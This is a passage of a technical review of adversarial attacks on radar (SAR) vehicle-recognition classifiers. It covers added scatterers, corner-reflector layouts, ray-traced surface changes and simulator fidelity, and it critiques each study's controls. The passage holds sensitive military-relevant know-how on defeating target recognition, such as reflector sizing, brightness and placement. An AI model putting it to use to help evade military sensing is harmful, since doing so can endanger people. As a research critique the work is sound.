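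Two of the smaller experiments, each on 100 images, show how much the results depend on the limits set for the scatterers. In the first, long scatterers fooled the networks on 57.5% of images and point-like ones on about 22%. The search could orient long scatterers only within the radar's 3° aperture, so each one faced the radar almost directly, which few real edges would do. In the second, Peng and colleagues raised the brightness limit for a single scatterer from the level of the brightest part of the vehicle to 1.5 dB above it, and the average fooling rate rose from 45.6% to 79.3%. They attribute much of the increase to a common processing step that divides the image by its brightest pixel, so that one very bright point dims the entire vehicle.

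### Scatterers in the shadow, and the on-target constraint

Some of SMGAA's starting positions are physically flawed because they lie in the vehicle's shadow, where the radar beam does not reach and a small reflector would return nothing. Peng and colleagues chose the shadow because its outline carries information about the vehicle's shape, and their maps of vulnerable spots do highlight shadowed areas. Starting on the vehicle or in its shadow gave 45.6%, compared with 20.9% for starting on the surrounding ground.

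The radar beam could still reach the top of a tall object placed in a vehicle's shadow. In the MSTAR test images, the beam arrives 15° above the horizontal, so a vehicle 2.5 m tall casts a shadow about 9 m long on flat ground. An object 3 m behind the vehicle's top edge would have to be taller than 1.7 m to be lit, and layover would then shift its lit top almost half a metre towards the radar in the image. SMGAA's formula doesn't include height or blocking, so it gives a dot in the shadow its full brightness.

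Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, keep the formula but require every scatterer to be on the vehicle. Besides the problem of illumination, they point out that the shadow moves when the radar views the vehicle from another side, and that anything attached to the vehicle travels with it. Their On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) adds a positioning score to the loss. The score is constant over the vehicle, so only the classifier's loss guides the search there. Outside the vehicle the score drops steeply, and this slope pulls back any scatterer that drifts off.

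Ye and colleagues tested nine networks, eight convolutional and one that treats the image as a graph, on 100 MSTAR images that all nine had classified correctly. They report significantly higher success rates for OTSA than for SMGAA, but show the rates only in a bar chart. The comparison favours OTSA because they ran SMGAA without requiring its scatterers to be on the vehicle, then deleted any that weren't before scoring the result. An attack designed around three scatterers may have been left with one or none. The gap therefore suggests that many of SMGAA's scatterers were off the vehicle, but it doesn't show that OTSA's search is better. A fairer comparison would confine SMGAA's scatterers to the vehicle from the start. With 100 images, a rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for each network.

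OTSA still computes its scatterers for one image from one direction. Ye and colleagues present the constraint as a step towards attacks on moving vehicles and from unknown directions. They plan to replace the flat scattering model with a three-dimensional one.

### Adding pictures is different from adding echoes

Moving the scatterers onto the vehicle makes another approximation worse. Take a vehicle pixel with an echo of amplitude 1 and add a scatterer with an echo of amplitude 0.5. The combined amplitude depends on the phase difference ψ between them:

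|1 + 0.5e^(jψ)| = √(1.25 + cos ψ)

Adding a scatterer's echo of amplitude 0.5 to an existing echo of amplitude 1 gives 1.5 if the echoes are in phase and 0.5 if they are opposed. The average over all phases is about 1.06, and for 42% of phases the scatterer darkens the pixel. Adding two magnitude images always gives 1.5. In shadow, where the existing echo might have an amplitude of 0.05, the true range is only 0.45 to 0.55, so adding magnitudes causes little error. Adding magnitudes is therefore most accurate where a low reflector cannot be lit and least accurate on the bright parts of a vehicle, where OTSA is designed to place its scatterers.

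Peng et al. and Ye et al. both add magnitudes in this way. Keeping the phase would only partly solve the problem. A pixel covers about 20 cm, or about 13 full phase cycles along the line of sight, so knowing a position to the nearest pixel doesn't determine the phase. An experimenter could repeat each test with many random phases and report the spread of fooling rates, without new radar data.

### Surfaces that alter the phase

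Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, call attacks such as SMGAA "pseudo-physical" because they apply the scattering formula to an image that has already been formed. They propose two alternatives: changing how the object itself scatters the beam, or transmitting an interfering signal with finely controlled amplitude and phase.

Metasurfaces and phase-switched screens belong to the first group. A metasurface is a thin, patterned sheet whose reflection the designer can choose and, in some designs, change electronically. If the sheet switches the phase of its echo, the processor treats the phase changes as if the echo's path had caused them, and spreads some of the energy along the image or moves it to places where there is no object. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) suggests that such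 screens could reproduce digital perturbations, but its experiments add calculated patterns to images in the usual way.

The same paper tests attacks with scattering centres when the attacker trains on simulated images but the target network has learned from measured ones. Three SMGAA scatterers fooled three target networks on only 26.25% of images on average, or 35.25% with a technique for improving transfer.

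### SAIPAS: one layout for every direction

SMGAA and OTSA assume that the attacker knows the direction from which the radar will look. In SAIPAS, Lemeire and colleagues drop this assumption. They look for a single arrangement of corner reflectors for each vehicle class that raises the classifier's loss on average over many views:

maximise (1/N) · Σ L(f(Iₙ + Rₙ(Θ)), y)

Iₙ is the MSTAR image of the vehicle from view n, Rₙ is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same view, and Θ is the layout of the reflectors. The layout gives each reflector a position on the ground plane and a tilt, and all of them share one rotation, so four reflectors need 13 numbers. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates, optimizes these numbers on views about 10° apart. Lemeire and colleagues then test the layout on other images about 2.5° apart.

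A corner reflector suits this purpose because each of its three plates reverses one component of the wave's direction, so a wave that hits all three goes back the way it came, over a wide range of angles. These rays all travel the same distance, so their echoes arrive in step and add up. A single flat plate does this only when it faces the radar squarely. Lemeire and colleagues calculate the returns for fifteen routes through the reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. They report that this method, published by Polycarpou and colleagues in 1995, agrees closely with measurements.

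The program then passes the calculated echo through a model of the radar. It delays and weakens a chirp for each position along a straight flight path, removes the carrier frequency and focuses the resulting data as described earlier. This addresses part of Ruan and colleagues' complaint, since blur and sidelobes (the faint streaks around a bright point) now come from a simulated imaging process. The vehicle, however, is still a finished MSTAR image, combined with the reflectors only at the end. The metadata provide the frequency, bandwidth and range, but Lemeire and colleagues had to estimate the platform's speed and the length and rate of the pulses from similar radars. They adjusted these estimates until the simulated images came into focus.

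It is also hard to place the reflectors consistently, because the vehicles are not perfectly centred in their images. Lemeire and colleagues rotate all the images of a vehicle to a common heading, average them and draw a rectangle around the result. They then fit this rectangle to each image, favouring positions where the side facing the radar is bright. The reflectors keep a fixed position relative to the rectangle, so any error in the fit moves them relative to the real vehicle.

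The table gives the average fooling rates for the AConvNet network.

| Reflectors | Layout and knowledge of the direction | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Optimised, direction unknown | 40.7 |
| 4 | Optimised, direction unknown | 69.1 |
| 4 | Random, same angular coverage | 7.4 |
| 4 | Optimised on views 90° apart | 37.0 |
| 8 | Optimised, direction unknown | 82.2 |
| 1 | Optimised, direction known to within 45° | 47.3 |
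| 1 | Optimised, direction known exactly | 99.2 |

Each reflector gives a strong return over about 90° of azimuth. Four can cover the full circle, but three leave a quarter of it uncovered. If three worked as well as four wherever one was visible, the rate would be about 52%, so the gap in coverage explains only part of the drop to 40.7%. With eight, two are always visible to the radar.

Lemeire and colleagues obtained the 99.2% figure by optimising the reflector's position for one image and scoring it on that same image. The figure shows that the search nearly always finds a position that works for a known image, but it doesn't measure whether that position works on a new one. The 47.3% figure comes from positions optimised on one view and tested on others up to 45° away. The drop shows that a position found for one view loses much of its effect within that range.

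### Why the random layouts matter

Most of the 69.1% success rate must come from where the reflectors stand and how they tilt, because random layouts with the same angular coverage fooled the network only 7.4% of the time. Without this comparison, the result might only have shown that a classifier trained on bare vehicles fails whenever bright points are added to the image, in which case ordinary clutter such as a fence or a parked car would cause similar trouble.

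That is good evidence for a weakness in the network, but it is also a problem for the attacker, because an attack that depends on exact placement will weaken as placement errors grow. With large enough errors, the fooling rate would presumably fall towards 7.4%. Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shifted single scatterers after the search had finished. The fooling rate dropped outside a fairly narrow range of shifts, and shifts towards or away from the radar reduced it more than shifts along the radar's path. Plotting the fooling rate of SAIPAS against placement error would show how precisely an attacker would have to install the reflectors.

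Lemeire and colleagues refuse to compare rates such as 69.1% and SMGAA's 87.2%. Digital attacks can share a pixel budget, which makes their rates comparable on the same data. Attacks with modelled objects have no common budget, and each group decides how bright an object may be, where it may stand and how it appears in the image. "Trivially high fooling rates may be achieved at the expense of realism", they write. SMGAA's results support this view, since its rate rose from 45.6% to 79.3% when the brightness limit changed by 1.5 dB. If each paper included a random control, readers could at least compare how much each search adds under its own rules.

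### How bright would the reflectors be?

MSTAR's arbitrary brightness scale forced Lemeire and colleagues to assume a strength for their reflectors, but basic radar theory gives some idea of what it should be. Radar cross-section is the usual measure of how strongly an object returns a signal, in square metres. For a flat metal plate of area S facing the radar it is 4πS²/λ², where λ is the wavelength. A corner reflector made of three square plates of side a, seen from its best direction, acts like a flat plate of area √3·a², so its peak cross-section is

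σ = 12πa⁴/λ²

A corner reflector with the 0.3 m plates used in SAIPAS has a radar cross-section of about 313 m² at a wavelength of 3.12 cm. It occupies only 0.16 m² of the radar's view, but its cross-section is much larger because it sends the energy back in a narrow beam.

Radar textbooks give round values for the total radar cross-section of a vehicle at microwave frequencies: 100 m² for a car and 200 m² for a pickup truck. A radar with 30 cm resolution spreads that total over many pixels but concentrates the reflector's return in one or two. A reflector facing the radar should therefore be much brighter than a typical vehicle pixel, and often brighter than the brightest one.

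SAIPAS assumes the opposite, setting the reflector's peak brightness at half the vehicles' average maximum. If brightness means amplitude, half the amplitude is a quarter of the power, and the vehicle's brightest pixel would need a cross-section of about 1,250 m². If it means power, the figure is about 626 m². Neither is impossible, since a 0.3 m² flat panel facing the radar would have a cross-section of about 1,160 m². Armoured vehicles have many flat panels, but these produce such bright returns only at particular angles. At most angles around the vehicle, the simulated reflectors are therefore probably too faint for their stated size.

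The error may not matter much. An earlier version of the paper made the reflectors twice as bright, with the peak equal to the vehicles' average maximum. It reported 65.8% with four reflectors and 88.3% with eight, close to the current 69.1% and 82.2%. This is only a rough check, because other settings may also have changed between versions. Lemeire and colleagues add that an attacker could correct the brightness by resizing the plates. The echo's amplitude is proportional to a², so halving the plates' length cuts it to a quarter. The attacker would still have to know the right ratio, and an analyst or a simple filter might easily spot a reflector far brighter than the vehicle.

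### What the simulation leaves out

Lemeire and colleagues list several effects that they did not model, including waves bouncing between a reflector and the vehicle. A metal plate mounted near armour could form new corners with it, and the extra returns might help or hinder the attack.

Blocking by the vehicle is more likely to weaken the attack. SAIPAS does not model shadows, so a reflector on the far side of the vehicle appears at full strength. With four reflectors, only one faces the radar from any given direction, and the attack has no effect if the hull or turret hides it. Using eight reflectors provides a spare in case one is hidden. The search also ignores the vehicle's shape when placing reflectors, so some could obstruct a hatch, a sight or a moving part.

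Another difficulty is that the search chooses each reflector's position on the ground plane but not its height. The image of a reflector on a roof 2 m up would shift towards the radar by about half a metre in the 15° views and by 2 m in the steeper 45° views that MSTAR has for some classes, so no single ground position could compensate for both.

Lemeire and colleagues trained their networks on 70% of the MSTAR images but drew the views for the attack from the whole dataset, so the network had probably seen most of the test images during training. This could have made the attack harder rather than easier, since networks tend to be more confident about images they have already seen. MSTAR's lack of variety is the more serious limitation, because a layout optimised for one T-72 was never tested on a second T-72 parked somewhere else.

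## What does RaySAR compute, and what do attacks tested in it show?

SAIPAS combines simulated reflectors with finished images of vehicles, so it cannot show whether a turret would hide a reflector. A ray tracer can, because it calculates which surfaces the beam reaches in a three-dimensional model containing both the vehicle and the alteration. Two attacks on vehicle classifiers, SAR-AE-SFP and SAR-PATT, use a ray tracer called RaySAR. They change how strongly each part of the vehicle's surface reflects, without adding objects to the scene. RaySAR's developer built it for another purpose, and it calculates the positions of radar returns much more reliably than their brightness.

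### A tool for interpreting images of cities

By about 2010, satellites such as TerraSAR-X could image cities at a resolution of about 1 m. Buildings appeared in these images as patterns of bright points and lines, but researchers did not know in detail which parts of a building produced them. Stefan Auer developed RaySAR to find out, as part of a doctorate at the Technical University of Munich in cooperation with the German Aerospace Center (Auer, 2021). In his thesis, *3D Synthetic Aperture Radar Simulation for Interpreting Complex Urban Reflection Scenarios* (Auer, 2011), he put correct positions ahead of correct brightness, treated random scattering as negligible, and described the basic aim as "not to provide copies of SAR data".

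Auer adapted POV-Ray, an open-source program from 1991 for rendering realistic pictures, to calculate the paths of the radar signal. RaySAR became freely available in January 2016. In *RaySAR*, Auer, Bamler and Reinartz (2016) say one reason for releasing it was that there was still no free package for simulating SAR. The lack of a free alternative may also be why attack researchers chose it.

### From a 3D model to an image

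The user first supplies the scene's shape, usually as a mesh of flat polygons, and gives each surface a set of reflection coefficients. Small features affect the result, so for an X-band radar, Auer counts a model as detailed only if it contains every three-sided corner with sides longer than 10 cm. The virtual radar is a flat plane that sends out parallel rays, which is a good approximation when the scene is small and the sensor is distant.

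RaySAR then follows a ray from each cell of this plane into the scene. Where the ray meets a surface, the program checks that the radar illuminates the point and calculates how much signal returns from it. The ray continues in the mirror direction to the next surface, for up to five reflections in all. Two formulas give the strength of the return, one for diffuse reflection and one for specular (mirror-like) reflection:

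I_d = F_d · I · (N·L)^F_b

I_s = F_s · (N·H)^(1/F_r)

N is the direction perpendicular to the surface, L points towards the radar, and H lies halfway between the signal's incoming and outgoing directions. I is the strength of the incoming signal. The coefficients F_d and F_s, between 0 and 1, set the strength of diffuse and specular reflection. F_b is normally 1, and F_r describes roughness. For a moderately rough surface, Auer suggests an F_r of 0.0033, which makes the exponent about 303. Turning a panel 3.9° away from the radar then halves its specular return, while the diffuse return halves only at 60°.

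Each return has a position, a strength and a count of its reflections. The program lays a grid over the returns and adds up those that fall in the same pixel. It can add the strengths alone, or it can give each return a phase of −4πr/λ, where r is its range and λ the wavelength, so that returns can also cancel. RaySAR simulates no pulses, flight path or focusing. It directly calculates where a focused return would appear, using the rule that range is half the total length of the path. For a signal that bounces twice, the path has three parts:

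r = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 2

### Why a wall and the ground produce one bright line

Suppose the radar looks down at 45° towards a vertical wall on flat ground. The corner where they meet is 100 m from the sensor plane, measured along the beam. A ray that hits the wall at height h has travelled 100 − h/√2, because a point higher up the wall is closer to the radar. The wall reflects the ray down to the ground, which it reaches h in front of the wall after a further √2·h. The ground then sends it back to the sensor plane, again over a distance of 100 − h/√2. The total is

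(100 − h/√2) + √2·h + (100 − h/√2) = 200

because 2h/√2 equals √2·h. The height drops out, and half the total is 100 m, the range of the corner. At a height of 4 m, for instance, the three parts are 97.17, 5.66 and 97.17 m. Paths from every height on the wall therefore accumulate at the same range and form a bright line along its foot. The direct return from the point 4 m up has a range of 97.17 m, so it appears closer to the radar, in the layover.

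In *Ray Tracing and SAR-Tomography for 3D Analysis of Microwave Scattering* (2009), Auer, Zhu and colleagues obtained such a line by simulating a 20 m cube at 45°. With a stepped block, two corners at different heights merged into one line, because raising a corner and moving it back by the same distance leaves its range unchanged at this angle. They also modelled the Las Vegas convention centre and a nearby plaza as boxes 24 m and 3 m high. The simulated returns matched the peaks in a height profile they derived from 16 TerraSAR-X images. They could not check the relative brightness of the peaks because they had no measurements of the surfaces.

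The side of a vehicle and the ground form the same kind of corner, so a radar wave can bounce off both before returning to the sensor. RaySAR models this double bounce and accounts for surfaces hidden from the radar behind others, two effects that the attacks with added scatterers leave out.

### Where three simulators agree

*Potentials and limitations of SAR image simulators* (Balz, Hammer and Auer, 2015) compares RaySAR with two other programs, CohRaS and SARViz. Each researcher had helped to develop one of the three programs.

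| | RaySAR | CohRaS | SARViz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Ray tracing | Ray tracing | Fast graphics rendering, with limited ray tracing |
| Reflections simulated in the building test | Up to 5 | Up to 5 | Up to 2 |
| Adds returns with phase | Optional | Yes | No |
| Speckle | None | From randomly placed points | Random noise that multiplies the image |
| Listed use | Analysis of stable reflectors, change detection | Target classification | Real-time simulation |

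RaySAR, SARViz and CohRaS were compared on a simple building, a silo and the Eiffel Tower. The outlines of layover and shadow largely matched, although SARViz made a sizeable error at the top of the silo. Brightness differed between the simulators. On a line across the building, the double bounce was much brighter than a window frame in RaySAR, about as bright in SARViz, and in between in CohRaS. An attack that depends on the exact ratio between two bright points on a vehicle might therefore work in one simulator and fail in another.

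RaySAR can add returns with phase, but this does not produce speckle. CohRaS imitates speckle by placing six random points per pixel on each polygon, and RaySAR has nothing comparable. Instead of speckle, Balz and colleagues noticed a regular pattern on the ground in RaySAR's images, which arises when the program sorts discrete rays into a grid.

Auer left polarisation (the direction in which the wave oscillates) out of RaySAR, along with diffraction at edges and the effect of a material's electrical properties on how its reflection varies with angle. Switching to another program would not obviously help. The formulas Balz and colleagues give for CohRaS also omit polarisation, and their silo test treats edges purely geometrically. They do say CohRaS has a material model that users can adjust to match real images. In RaySAR, the user chooses the reflection coefficients. Auer usually set the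 specular coefficient to 0.7, a value based on calculations for bare soil and meant for city surfaces rather than vehicle steel.

None of the three programs simulates the flight along the synthetic aperture. A chain of reflections that lines up from a single viewpoint therefore produces a bright spot at full strength. Balz and colleagues point out that a real radar would show such a spot only if the chain held over much of the aperture. Vehicles have many small plates and recesses, so these spots could appear often in their simulated images. Balz and colleagues also conclude that simulators for target classification typically need a sophisticated reflection model that includes polarisation, and they do not list classification among RaySAR's uses.

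### SAR-AE-SFP: fading a vehicle into the ground

Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, start with 3D vehicle models that consist of thousands of small facets. The attack moves the diffuse and specular coefficients of each facet towards those of the surrounding ground:

F_new = (1 − w) · F_vehicle + w · F_ground

A facet is unchanged at w = 0 and reflects like the ground at w = 1. The weights start at random values, and the attack adjusts them to raise the classifier's loss.

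RaySAR does not supply gradients, so Cui and colleagues estimate them by finite differences. They increase some of the weights by a small amount, render the images again and divide the change in the loss by that amount. Testing every facet separately would take too long, so they split the facets into 20 groups and go through them 25 times, working on one group at a time. If they change all the weights in a group together, as this shortcut suggests, each new set of images gives only one slope for the whole group. The search could then brighten or darken a group but could hardly create a detailed pattern within it.

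Cui and colleagues also trained the classifiers on RaySAR images. They rendered each vehicle at every degree of azimuth and a single elevation angle, then used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing. If the split was random, the training set contained a view of the same vehicle only 1° away for about 91% of test images. The classifiers' 100% test accuracy is unsurprising with such similar images and no simulated speckle. The table gives the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, on 36 views of each vehicle after an attack.

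| Vehicle | Random changes to the coefficients (%) | SAR-AE-SFP (%) | Views misclassified under SAR-AE-SFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRDM-2 | 100.00 | 0.00 | 36 |
| 2S1 | 88.89 | 2.78 | 35 |
| ZIL-131 | 100.00 | 13.89 | 31 |
| T-72 | 100.00 | 16.67 | 30 |
| ZSU-23-4 | 100.00 | 80.56 | 7 |
| BTR-60 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |

Because accuracy before the attack was 100%, the fooling rate is 100% minus the accuracy under attack. It averages 64% over the six vehicles. The rate also depends on the network, and for views of the T-72 it was 17% against a Vision Transformer and 100% against DenseNet121.

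A strength of the design is that each vehicle keeps the same altered surface from every direction. Cui and colleagues tested the T-72's coefficients on 360 views, most of which they had not used in the search. The success rate, averaged over ten networks, was 84.17% in the best 60° sector and 48.00% in the worst. They suggest that the attack worked better on one side because the virtual camera was closer to the vehicle there. But with Auer's parallel rays, distance would make no difference.

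### Would a uniformly darker vehicle work as well?

Cui and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, giving every facet the same weight, which would fade the whole vehicle evenly towards the ground. Their attack can only mix the vehicle's coefficients with the ground's, so it presumably causes some of this fading too. They attribute part of the attack's success to the changed contrast between vehicle and background.

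Some of their results fit this explanation. Altered vehicles computed for one network sometimes fooled another network more often than the original one, which is easier to understand if the images had lost contrast than if the attack had exploited one network's peculiarities. The BTR-60's resistance to the attack may also fit. A classifier has to choose some class even for a very faint vehicle, and if ResNet50 tended to choose "BTR-60", attacks on the BTR-60 itself would usually fail. Cui and colleagues instead think it resisted because its outline and texture differ from those of the other vehicles. A list of the classes that ResNet50 assigned to the other five vehicles would show whether it favored "BTR-60".

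The random changes are some evidence against the explanation, because they had no effect on five of the six vehicles. But it is unclear how much they darkened the vehicles. If the increases and decreases in brightness cancelled out, the average stayed the same and the changes did not test fading.

A proper control would use the same average weight as the attack but spread it evenly over the vehicle. If accuracy fell as far, the optimisation would have contributed nothing. The classifier would still be depending on one fixed contrast between vehicle and ground, but training on images with varied contrast might remove this weakness. An image of a fully faded vehicle also contains less information about the vehicle's class, so some errors may be unavoidable for any classifier.

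Cui and colleagues also suggest that the attack succeeds on larger networks because these overfit the speckle in the background. RaySAR generates no speckle, so unless the researchers added noise separately, the networks had none to learn. The networks could instead have learned the regular pattern that RaySAR leaves on the ground.

### SAR-PATT: three simulated vehicles among measured ones

*SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) comes from the same university as SAR-AE-SFP and shares several of its authors. Luo and colleagues wanted to attack a classifier that had learned from measured as well as simulated images, so they combined ten classes from MSTAR with three vehicles rendered in RaySAR (a car, a jeep and a van). Six networks trained on these 13 classes reached test accuracies between 92.4% and 98.7%. Luo and colleagues attacked only the three simulated vehicles, for which they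 had 3D models.

Luo and colleagues' attack has two stages. In the first, which they call digital, RaySAR produces a list of returns, each with a position and a strength, and the attack adjusts the strengths to fool the network. It can adjust them directly because adding the returns up into pixels is a simple operation with a known gradient. The attack keeps the strengths between 0 and 1, penalises large changes and discards very small ones.

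In the second stage, the program assigns each altered return to the nearest triangle of the 3D model. If several returns fall on one triangle, it keeps the one with the largest change. It then searches for a diffuse coefficient that would reproduce the desired strength. RaySAR renders the vehicle again with the new coefficients. Luo and colleagues call the resulting images physical. The table gives the average fooling rates over the six networks.

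| Vehicle | Triangles in the model | Altered returns (%) | Altered surface, rendered again (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 207,830 | 99.02 | 97.87 |
| Van | 139,097 | 92.58 | 76.60 |
| Jeep | 93,927 | 77.14 | 67.02 |

The abstract gives only the highest of the final figures, 97.87%. Rates for individual networks varied far more than the averages. On the van, the rate for VGG-16 fell from 95.52% to 26.39% once the changes had to fit onto triangles, while the rate for ResNet-50 rose slightly. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to the van's larger altered triangles, each of which can match only one of the returns that fall on it. The finding is useful because it shows how much of its effect a computed pattern can lose when the attacker has less control over the surface.

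The fooling rate also depends partly on how finely the car model is divided into triangles. If the car has about 30 m² of outer surface, the average one of its 200,000 triangles covers less than 1.5 cm² and is narrower than the 3 cm wavelength. Auer's simplifications assume that most reflections come from objects more than ten wavelengths (about 30 cm) across, and only about 330 patches of that size would fit on the car. A real radar would not register 200,000 separate triangles with independently adjustable brightness, and the attack might be much weaker with a few hundred patches.

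Luo and colleagues calculate a new set of coefficients for each viewing direction. They describe their attack as robust to changes in direction because the fooling rates for each vehicle stay similar across the directions they tested. These results show that the procedure can usually find an alteration for a given direction, but not whether one alteration would work from many. They name such an attack as future work.

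### Can the networks tell simulated images from measured ones?

The images of the three attacked vehicles (a car, a jeep and a van) are simulated, while those of the other ten classes are measured, so a network can narrow 13 classes down to three without using any features of the vehicle. RaySAR's images lack the speckle found in measured images, and may also differ from them in the brightness of the ground and the pattern left by the grid. High accuracy on the three vehicles may therefore show only that the network can tell RaySAR's images from measured ones and then separate three civilian vehicles.

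This affects what a successful attack means. If the altered cars were mostly classified as jeeps or vans, the experiment was in effect an attack on a three-class simulated problem, and the measured images played little part. If they were classified as tanks, the network confused images from two very different sources, and its behaviour on such unfamiliar inputs may not be a good guide to its behaviour on measured cars. Luo and colleagues show examples of wrong classes but do not count them.

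In the transfer tests, altered surfaces computed for other networks fooled VGG-16 on an average of only 1.56% of images, compared with 81.89% for ResNet-50. VGG-16 may have relied more on the background, which the attack does not change. Researchers could test this by covering the vehicles and checking whether the networks can still separate the simulated classes from the measured ones.

The experiments also have no baseline. Luo and colleagues say they aimed to show that the attack is feasible rather than how strong it is. Still, random changes to the same number of triangles would have shown how much of the 67% to 98% came from the optimisation.

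### What researchers mean by "physical"

Luo and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both tested simulated physical attacks, since neither project used radar to record an altered vehicle. Luo and colleagues define a physical attack as one that changes either the real environment or a "physical simulator", so they count rendering a model again as an attack in the physical world and report their results that way. Cui and colleagues call their images "real physics adversarial examples" and earlier attacks with scatterers "pseudo physics".

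Other papers also describe simulated attacks as physical. Ye and colleagues call their method a "scatterer-based physical adversarial attack", although they calculate the scatterers with a formula. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* (Cui, Shao and Li, 2023) reports a simulation experiment. The title of SAIPAS is more careful, putting "Simulating" before "physical adversarial attacks". Sometimes "physical" means only that the altered quantity has a physical interpretation, such as reflectivity. Computer vision readers may expect it to mean that somebody altered a real object and photographed it. Readers who assume that the 97.87% result was obtained that way will greatly overestimate the evidence.

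### What tests in RaySAR can establish

RaySAR suits questions about geometry. Auer simulated a corner reflector with 1.5 m edges and found its triple bounce concentrated in a single pixel, as expected from experiments with real reflectors. A researcher could place SAIPAS's reflectors on a 3D vehicle and count the directions from which the hull or turret hides them. The reflectors' brightness relative to the vehicle would remain uncertain, but if the vehicle hid them, the attack would fail at any brightness.

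Researchers can also use the program to test how a particular classifier responds to controlled changes. With the shape and viewpoint fixed, they can compare an optimised surface with a random one and a uniformly faded one, or make the patches larger until the attack stops working. These comparisons are informative even if the absolute fooling rates are wrong, provided the researchers repeat them with different coefficients and in a second simulator. An attack that needs patches of a square centimetre, or exact brightness ratios on which simulators disagree, is a poor candidate for an expensive test with a real radar.

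In a stricter test, only the attacker uses the simulator, as in the synthetic-to-measured experiment with SMGAA. The attack then can't succeed merely because both sides share the simulator's flaws. *Enhancing SAR-ATR Systems' Resistance to S2M Attacks via FUA* describes an extreme version, in which the attacker knows nothing about the target network's design, parameters, training data or outputs. The final test still requires measured images of the vehicle.

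## How closely do simulated radar images match measured ones?

One way to test a simulator is to train a classifier only on its images and see how well it recognises measured ones. The drop in performance is called the synthetic-to-measured gap, a term that also covers the weakening of attacks when they are transferred from simulated to measured images. Nobody has to decide how alike two images should look, but the test detects only differences in the features that the classifier uses.

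### Why SAMPLE is easier than field use

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released the SAMPLE dataset (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) for comparing simulated radar images with measured ones. It contains 1,345 measured images of ten vehicles, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same direction. The azimuths range only from 10° to 80°, which excludes views from directly in front, behind and the side. The depression angles range from 14° to 17°.

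Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, explain why high scores on SAMPLE can mislead. SAMPLE's makers modelled the same vehicles that the radar had recorded, and used notes and photographs from the measurement campaign to get the details right. They also shifted each measured image until the vehicle lined up with the one in the matching simulated image. This alignment isn't possible in the field, because choosing the matching image requires knowing which vehicle was measured.

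One training method that Inkawhich and colleagues tried on SAMPLE reached 91.09% accuracy. When Camus and colleagues tested it without the alignment and added measured images of other versions of the BMP-2 and T-72, accuracy fell to 47.87%, although the simulated training images were the same.

### From 24% to 88% on MSTAR

Camus and colleagues generated their own training set with MOCEM, a simulator that Scalian DS develops for the French defence ministry. They downloaded one 3D model per class from the internet, without trying to match them to the measured vehicles. The bulldozer model was 25 cm too wide and had its blade raised, and some turrets pointed the wrong way. A standard network trained on these images recognised 23.52% of the MSTAR test images, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

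They then applied domain randomisation, which varies the simulated conditions widely in the hope that the real ones fall within the range. Each time the network receives an image, the program gives it a new resolution, noise level, ground clutter and vehicle position, and deletes half of the brightest points at random. Together with adversarial training, a larger network and averaging, this raised accuracy to 75.34%. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) is similar but separates the vehicle from the clutter and randomises each. In 2025 Delhommé and colleagues varied the properties of scattering centres using MOCEM and reached almost 71%, below the 2022 result.

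Two further studies changed the simulation itself. In 2025, Camus and colleagues compared MOCEM with Salsa, a newer simulator from the same company, using the same vehicle models, materials and training method. MOCEM searches a vehicle model for shapes known to return strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each contribution with a formula. Salsa traces dense rays through up to five bounces and adds up their contributions, which produces the strong echoes. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, August 2026) varied the ground under the vehicles. The table lists each change and the accuracy on measured MSTAR images before and after it.

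| Year | Change | Kind of change | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Shift the training images at random | Augmentation | 23.52 | 43.06 |
| 2022 | Randomise clutter, noise, resolution and bright points | Augmentation | 43.06 | 50.48 |
| 2022 | Add adversarial training | Training method | 50.48 | 66.70 |
| 2022 | Use a larger network and average predictions | Training method | 66.70 | 75.34 |
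| 2025 | Replace MOCEM with Salsa | Physics | 80.58 | 86.35 |
| 2025 | Train on images from both | Variety of physics | 86.35 | 87.91 |
| 2026 | Let waves bounce between the vehicle and flat ground | Physics | 77.93 | 79.43 |
| 2026 | Roughen the ground (best of nine surfaces) | Physics | 79.43 | 86.42 |
| 2026 | Mix all nine surfaces | Augmentation with physics | 86.42 | 86.5 |

The 2022 changes more than tripled accuracy without improving how MOCEM calculates an echo. Randomisation can help more than the second row shows, because that row's starting point used the clutter level that happened to suit MSTAR best. With the least suitable level, accuracy started at 25.53%. In a smaller test with five classes, increasing the number of simulated training images from 386 to 2,215 also raised accuracy, from 64.08% to 78.82%.

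More accurate physics brought smaller gains, but the training method was already strong. In the 2025 comparison, Salsa's images included rough ground, and Salsa led MOCEM by 5.77 points. In 2026, Salsa with flat ground scored 79.43%, slightly below MOCEM's 80.58%. Salsa's earlier lead may therefore owe more to the rough ground than to ray tracing. The two studies used different training settings, so confirming this would require testing both simulators with the same ground.

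The gain from combining the simulators is less certain. It is 50 of the 3,203 test images, or 1.56 percentage points, which is smaller than the variation of up to 1.8 points in 2022 depending on which ten networks Camus and colleagues averaged. The result for the best rough surface is also partly luck, since they identified that surface from the MSTAR test results. Mixing the surfaces avoids that choice, and averaging five networks trained on the mixture gave 87% accuracy. All these studies tested on the same public images, which makes it easy to tune a method to them unintentionally. But Camus and colleagues report similar results on another radar's images of different targets, which the team that trained the networks had never seen.

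Some of the remaining errors have little to do with simulation. The networks trained on images from both simulators mistook 20.4% of T-72 images for the similar T-62, and counting the two as one class raises accuracy from 87.91% to 92.14%. Differences between vehicles account for part of the apparent gap between simulated and measured images, and they cause errors even when the training images are measured. When Camus and colleagues trained a network on measured images that included only one version of the T-72, it recognised 93.44% of test images of that version but 71.59% of those of other versions.

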